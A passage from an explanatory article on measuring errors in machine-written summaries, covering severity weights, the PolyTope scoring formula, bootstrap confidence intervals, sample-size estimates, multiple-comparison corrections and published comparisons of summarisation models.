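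Annotators therefore can't disagree about severity once they agree on the error. In a check on 20 documents, their scores had a correlation of 0.86. But the severity levels in the table don't depend on an error's consequences. Any misreported number counts as critical, so "12,500 scans" in a summary of the classifier note would be as severe as the false 91% for hospital B.

The score deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 10 for a critical one, relative to the number of words:

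score = (1 − (minor + 5 × major + 10 × critical) / words) × 100

One news story reported that two French tourists had burned a quokka, a small Australian animal, with a lit aerosol spray. A 72-word machine summary blamed the detectives instead. It had three critical errors and one major one, so the printed formula gives (1 − 35/72) × 100 = 51.4. The published score is 75.69, which matches the formula only if every deduction is halved. The scores for whole systems also fit halved deductions. The halving doesn't change the ranking, but anyone who uses the printed formula will get lower scores than the published ones.

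Three annotators with a background in linguistics each marked 50 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with ten machine summaries per article. They did not know which system had written which summary, and they checked one another's work. These are the results for all 150 articles, with the four most common error types:

| System | Additions | Omissions | Intrinsic inaccuracies | Duplications | All errors | Errors per 1,000 words | Score |
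|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 135 | 115 | 2 | 2 | 254 | 30 | 89.37 |
| BertSumExt (extractive) | 160 | 185 | 0 | 9 | 354 | 37 | 86.03 |
| SummaRuNNer (extractive) | 156 | 193 | 0 | 36 | 385 | 39 | 85.43 |
| Lead-3 (extractive) | 329 | 196 | 0 | 17 | 542 | 55 | 81.96 |
| BertSumExtAbs | 165 | 213 | 7 | 3 | 389 | 48 | 81.52 |
| Pointer-Generator with coverage | 143 | 256 | 16 | 11 | 426 | 56 | 77.80 |
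| TextRank (extractive) | 272 | 309 | 0 | 12 | 593 | 61 | 77.07 |
| Pointer-Generator | 117 | 286 | 14 | 68 | 485 | 70 | 72.55 |
| Bottom-Up | 207 | 287 | 68 | 6 | 575 | 84 | 67.99 |
| Sequence-to-sequence | 125 | 329 | 304 | 139 | 943 | 160 | 36.61 |

All ten systems predate the chatbot era, so the ranking is out of date. The extractive systems select whole sentences from the source. Lead-3, which takes only the first three sentences, still ranked fourth.

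The table contains a real example of the reversal described for models A and B. Lead-3 made more errors than Pointer-Generator (542 against 485) but fewer per 1,000 words (55 against 70), because its summaries were longer (roughly 66 words against 46).

The separate columns also show what each technical improvement did. Pointer-Generator, which can copy words from the source, made 14 intrinsic inaccuracies, while the plain sequence-to-sequence system, which cannot, made 304. Adding "coverage", which discourages a model from returning to passages it has already used, cut duplications from 68 to 11 but raised additions from 117 to 143. Bottom-Up ranked fifth of the ten on ROUGE-1, the usual automatic measure of shared words, but ninth on PolyTope, partly because it misrepresented its sources more often than most.

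Human-written summaries of the same articles scored 96.41. They lost points mainly for content that was not in the article, such as "on Wednesday" where the article gave April 1. The earlier argument about checking summaries only against the source also applies here.

Huang and colleagues concluded that extractive systems were generally better than comparable systems that wrote their own sentences. That conclusion depends on PolyTope's error categories, which don't include verbatim copying. If each of the 450 sentences that Lead-3 copied counted as a major error, its score would fall from 82 to about 71. Some of the other systems also copied long passages, so their scores would fall too, and the new ranking is hard to predict. Someone who needs rewording rather than excerpts therefore can't rely on the published ranking.

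### Where severity weights come from

PolyTope's weights of 1, 5 and 10 follow a convention in translation research. Freitag and colleagues kept the weight of a minor error at 1, tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error, and resampled their data to see how stable the ranking of systems was with each weight. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and telling systems apart. They also told annotators to mark no more than five errors per segment, choosing the most severe, which kept long segments from dominating the score.

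*Error Span Annotation* reached nearly the same figure with a different method. Its annotators marked errors and gave each translation an overall score, and the researchers then searched for the error weights that best reproduced those scores. The best match counted one major error as 4.8 minor ones. A third test, in *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024), compared several sets of weights on translations of user-generated content and found 1, 5 and 10 the most stable.

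Stability is a poor reason to use these weights for summaries, though, because weights can give the same ranking every time and still count the errors that hurt readers too little. Translators' overall scores also reflect what matters to translators, which may differ from what matters to a doctor or a lawyer.

Some recent schemes weight critical errors more heavily. *LQM* (2026), a taxonomy for marking errors in machine translations, uses weights of 1, 5 and 25, divides by the number of words as PolyTope does, and sets negative scores to zero. Suppose the invented 33-word summary of the classifier note appeared in advice to doctors, so that the false 91% was critical. That error alone would reduce the score to 24, a second critical error would reduce it to zero, and further errors would not change it. The floor at zero therefore hides differences between bad short texts, so evaluators comparing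 short summaries should average the raw deductions instead.

The most useful check is to recompute the ranking with two or three plausible sets of error weights. If the same model ranks first each time, the choice of weights hardly matters. If the top model changes, the report should give each ranking and explain which readers it suits.

Any weighted total should also appear beside the error counts for each category, because totals alone can hide a difference that matters to the choice of model. Model A makes 2.6 errors per text and B makes 1.8, but without overlength A makes 1.4 and B makes 1.6. If a stricter length limit would fix A's padding, A might be the better choice even for the editor who counts repairs.

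### How certain the difference is

A difference between averages may come from the particular sources the evaluator happened to choose. To find out how much it could vary, evaluators resample the sources, a method called the bootstrap. Suppose, again as an invented example, that A and B had written about only five sources:

| Source | Errors in A's text | Errors in B's text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
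| 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The steps are:

1. Subtract B's errors from A's for each source.
2. Draw five sources at random, allowing repeats. A draw of sources 1, 3, 3, 4 and 5 gives differences of 1, 2, 2, 0 and 1.
3. Average them, which here gives 1.2.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

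For these numbers, the range is 0.2 to 1.4. It excludes zero, which evaluators usually read as a sign that the difference is real.

Subtracting within each source is called pairing. Source 1 was hard for both models, and pairing removes that shared difficulty. The standard error of the difference, a measure of its uncertainty, is 0.37 with pairing. If the two models had produced the same counts on different sources, the standard error would be 0.89, and the difference of 0.8 could easily be due to chance. *Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026) used this paired design to compare models that write radiology reports. In each of 1,000 rounds, the researchers drew a sample from 1,755 cases and scored every model on it.

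Errors in the same text are not independent, so the evaluator must resample whole sources. A model that misreads one table, for example, may make four contradictions from it. In *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026), a study of search systems, one collection had 4,303 questions about 1,508 documents, so treating every question as independent would have overstated the sample size about threefold. The effect was mild in *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which compared pairs of research proposals. Resampling whole groups of related pairs widened the intervals by 11% to 27% for the four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the models' order was the same in all 10,000 resamples.

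Annotators are a source of uncertainty too. Steen and Markert simulated studies in which all the systems were equally good, so any significant difference was a false alarm. With 100 documents, three judgments per summary and the same three annotators throughout, standard tests raised a false alarm in about 40% of the simulations instead of the intended 5%. The tests treated the judgments as independent, although they all reflected the tastes of the same three people. Dividing the work among more annotators reduces this problem. In their own study, they split 100 documents into 20 blocks and gave each block to a different group of three people, who judged every system's summaries in it. Averaging within each block gives 20 independent results, which suit simple tests. The alternative is to use mixed-effects models, which have separate terms for annotators and documents.

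The interval in the five-source example is misleading. A made at least as many errors as B on every source, so no resample can put A ahead, but a sixth source might have changed that. Small evaluations used to be common. Of the 95 human evaluations of summaries from 2017 to 2019 that Steen and Markert surveyed, 51 used fewer than 35 documents and 47 reported no statistical test.

A rough formula gives the number of sources needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level:

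sources ≈ 7.85 × (rate of A + rate of B) / (rate of A − rate of B)²

The calculation assumes that errors occur at random and that the two models' errors are unrelated. Detecting the difference between totals of 2.6 and 1.8 then takes about 54 sources, while detecting the difference between contradiction rates of 0.3 and 0.5 takes about 157. Pairing reduces these numbers, and errors that cluster in a few bad texts increase them. An evaluation large enough to compare totals may be far too small to compare models on the error that matters most. *evalci* (2026) describes software that does such calculations for right-or-wrong scores and can also resample whole groups.

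### Two comparisons of models

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* is one of the more careful recent comparisons, although its human evaluation used ratings rather than error marks. It compared human-written summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, all from early 2026. The human evaluation covered 1,820 sources, from Chinese novels to EU laws. For each source, three annotators saw the text and all six summaries together, in random order and without names, and nobody told them that a person had written one. They rated informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness from 1 to 5, then ranked the six. Only 167 of the 787 applicants had passed the entry test, which compared their ratings with experts' ratings.

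Human-written summaries ranked above a given model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and the type of source, and scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness. GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than people for coherence. For conciseness, only Gemini differed significantly from the human writers. Someone choosing between a person and Claude would miss this trade-off if they saw only the overall ranking.

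The human summaries were public, so the models might have seen them during training. The researchers therefore paid 81 people to write 120 new ones without AI tools, with two hours for each summary. With the new summaries, the human lead over the models on content grew for all five kinds of source.

A 0.3-point gap in faithfulness ratings could come from a few serious contradictions or from many trivial additions, and these call for different remedies. Marking errors in a sample of the same summaries would show which kind of error is responsible.

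Error marks don't always separate models, however. The writers who edited paragraphs for the LAMP collection did not know whether GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.1 70B had written each one. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the edits fell into the seven categories in similar proportions for all three models, though GPT-4o wrote somewhat more purple prose and Llama more redundant exposition. After editing a paragraph, the writers also rated the original from 1 to 10. All three models averaged 4.5 on fiction, and 5.2, 5.2 and 5.0 on non-fiction.

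The models may have had the same weaknesses, which is how Chakrabarty and colleagues interpreted the result, but the design would have made a modest difference hard to see. Each model answered a different third of the prompts, so the researchers couldn't compare the models prompt by prompt. The writers also differed greatly in strictness, with one giving a typical paragraph 7 and another giving it 2. The researchers corrected the ratings for this but could not remove all the noise. The categories may also have hidden differences between models. They covered faults that most of the writers had noticed in machine prose generally, so faults peculiar to one model were less likely to be included.

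By contrast, the DEFT error counts did distinguish between research systems. Kimi K2 made three times as many writing errors as Gemini. YapBench found large differences between models in excess length alone. A taxonomy that fails to distinguish models on one kind of task can therefore still distinguish them on another.

### How comparisons go wrong

**The prompt favours one model.** If a developer has refined a prompt on one model for months, that model will usually follow it best. Even a neutral change to the prompt can alter the result. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* repeated its human evaluation on 120 sources after replacing the detailed prompt with a single sentence. The win rate of human summaries rose from 42% to 50% on coherence, which erased the models' advantage, and from 71% to 75% on informativeness. Testing two or three differently worded prompts can show whether the ranking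 of the models depends on the wording.

**The choice of sources can favour one model.** The same work divided its popular-science sources into three groups by length and had language models rate the summaries. On the shortest papers, model summaries were slightly more coherent than human ones (0.03 points). On the longest, human summaries were more coherent by 0.13 points, and their lead in informativeness was 0.54 points, compared with 0.18 on the shortest. An evaluator who tests only short documents could pick a model that does badly on long ones.

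Error categories drawn from one model's texts can miss another model's faults. Suppose the evaluator had drawn up the list by reading only A's texts. A seldom copies, so the list might have no category for copying. B's total would then fall from 1.8 to 1.3 and A's only from 2.6 to 2.4, which makes B look better than it is. Overlapping categories also bias the comparison, because they inflate the count most for the model whose faults they cover. The evaluator should therefore build the list from an equal number of texts by each model.

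When *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* used language models as judges, it left out each model's ratings of its own summaries. Including those ratings moved GPT from 0.02 points behind the human writers on coherence to 0.13 ahead.

Testing more error categories or more models raises the chance of finding a difference by luck. An evaluator who tests four categories at the 5% level has up to a 19% chance of finding at least one difference between two equally good models. With DEFT's 14 categories, the chance is up to 51%. Five models form ten pairs, so comparing them in four categories takes 40 tests.

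In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs produced at least one false difference in 19% of the simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, reduced this to 4%. In real data from six small models that had answered 1,497 exam questions, the correction reduced the number of significantly different pairs from five of 15 to three.

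Mandujano Reyes recommends a single overall test of whether the models differ before comparing any pairs. The evaluator can choose one or two error categories in advance as the basis for the decision, such as contradictions in a medical summary, and correct for multiple testing only across those categories. Differences in the other categories are then tentative findings to check on new sources.
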